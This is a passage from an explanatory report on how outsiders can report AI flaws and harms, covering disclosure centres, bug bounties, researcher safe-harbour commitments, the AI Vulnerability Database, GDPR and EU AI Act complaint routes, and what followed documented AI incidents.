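No single centre coordinates reports of AI flaws, but the CERT Coordination Center, an established security team at Carnegie Mellon University, handles some of them. It reviews reports it receives through FLARE-AI and, where it sees good reason, arranges disclosure with the affected companies, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability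 Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describes it as handling cybersecurity vulnerabilities, so evidence that a chatbot misleads Polish speakers would probably not belong there.

Legal protection for researchers who test AI systems remains voluntary. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, published a commitment that companies can adopt and that covers AI research more broadly. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that companies that sign up agree not to sue researchers and to support them if others pursue them over authorised work. The commitment does not protect researchers who test other companies' systems.

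Company rules can also limit the kind of evidence an outsider collects. Longpre and Appel want reports to include how often a bad output appears. CyberScoop quotes an Anthropic disclosure policy under which security researchers should do only what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists. This makes sense for a break-in, where every repetition risks damage. Applied to a biased chatbot, the same rule would allow researchers to show that a biased output can occur, but discourage the hundreds of harmless repetitions needed to measure how often it does.

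Most bounties cover narrow classes of flaw. OpenAI's new programme pays up to $7,500 for severe problems that researchers can reproduce consistently, according to SecurityWeek. It may also pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

### The AI Vulnerability Database

Published reports can also help people other than the company that receives them. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a public catalogue run by a US non-profit. Its first release had 13 "vulnerabilities", each describing a general way for AI to fail, and 5 "reports", each documenting one example. AVID was meant to hold enough technical detail for others to reproduce a failure, unlike the AI Incident Database, which collects cases of deployed systems going wrong.

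Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* announced a rebuilt version of AVID with 277 new reports and a narrower focus on general-purpose AI. AVID has paused adding vulnerabilities because specialists don't agree on what an AI vulnerability is. The new reports come mainly from software security advisories and automated red-teaming tools, plus some failures reported by three technology companies. Typical entries describe ways to delete files or get past access controls.

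Developers can use the records in the AVID database, but these contain little of what communities find. A count of the entries therefore reflects which tools feed the database more than which harms are common. The project had planned more community involvement, and Brown Institute's *AVID* describes a 2023–24 proposal for community-led editing, a community-led taxonomy of failures and participatory workshops.

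### Legal routes open to outsiders

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the oldest of the main European routes and still among the most useful. Since May 2018, it has required organisations to answer data access requests, normally within a month. Uber's drivers relied on the British equivalent. The GDPR also gives people a right to compensation, which can cover distress as well as lost money. A legal analysis discussed in the European AI & Society Fund's *How the AI accountability Community of Practice helps collectively shape the direction* recommends using it where possible, because the EU's newer AI Act offers few remedies.

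The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken it can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be a victim, so a tenants' association could use this route. But the authority only has to take complaints "into account" in its work (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*), and the complainant has no right to a remedy. Enforcement can start only where a country has set up its authority, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

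Some complaints go to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the office supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large platforms and search engines. If a supplier built a housing chatbot for an EU city on another company's model, a complaint about it would normally go to the national authority. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* requires complainants to identify themselves, name the country and describe the alleged breach in detail. Only people with a professional connection to an AI company can report anonymously, through a separate channel.

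The larger obstacle is that many of the relevant duties are not yet in force. Bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and providers' main transparency duties since August 2026. But the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which include many tools used in hiring and welfare. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Until then, a group could prove that a hiring tool works badly for disabled applicants without its maker having broken any high-risk duty under the Act, though data protection or discrimination law might still apply.

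The Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision has the same weakness. It covers decisions based on high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little use until the rules that define those systems apply.

### What happened after the harm came to light

Xiao and colleagues examined what followed 1,060 AI incidents in a public repository. The party responsible made a public statement in 51 per cent of them. A change in a product, a policy or the law followed in 28 per cent, and a penalty or compensation in 15 per cent. Compensation followed in 65 incidents, about 6 per cent. A language model did most of the sorting and matched human coders on 87 per cent of actions, so the smaller figures are rough. The repository also relies on news coverage, which favours prominent cases and can miss fixes made without publicity.

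The outcomes differ partly because some complaints are easier to check and fix than others. When the photo app FaceApp released a "hot" filter, users complained online that it reinforced racist, Eurocentric standards of beauty, and the company dropped it. Anyone with a photograph could check the complaint, with no need to estimate how many users the filter had offended, and the company could remove the filter without rebuilding the app.

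A court in Milan ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for damage to their reputation from autocomplete suggestions. That case had an identifiable claimant and a specific set of outputs, but the award compensated one person and would not by itself have protected others. The US Federal Trade Commission went further with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, banning it from using face recognition for five years and ordering it to adopt new privacy and oversight measures.

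Other findings had changed nothing by late 2024, when Xiao and colleagues collected their cases. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had challenged a Home Office algorithm that flags suspected sham marriages, alleging discrimination and breaches of data protection law, but the challenge was still unresolved. In New York, the news organisation ProPublica published an exposé of an analytics system that the consultancy McKinsey had worked on at the Rikers Island jail, and the jail kept using it. ProPublica could embarrass the authorities but could not order them to stop. The complaint about FaceApp may have succeeded where this one failed partly because FaceApp's users could delete the app, while people held at Rikers could not opt out of the system.
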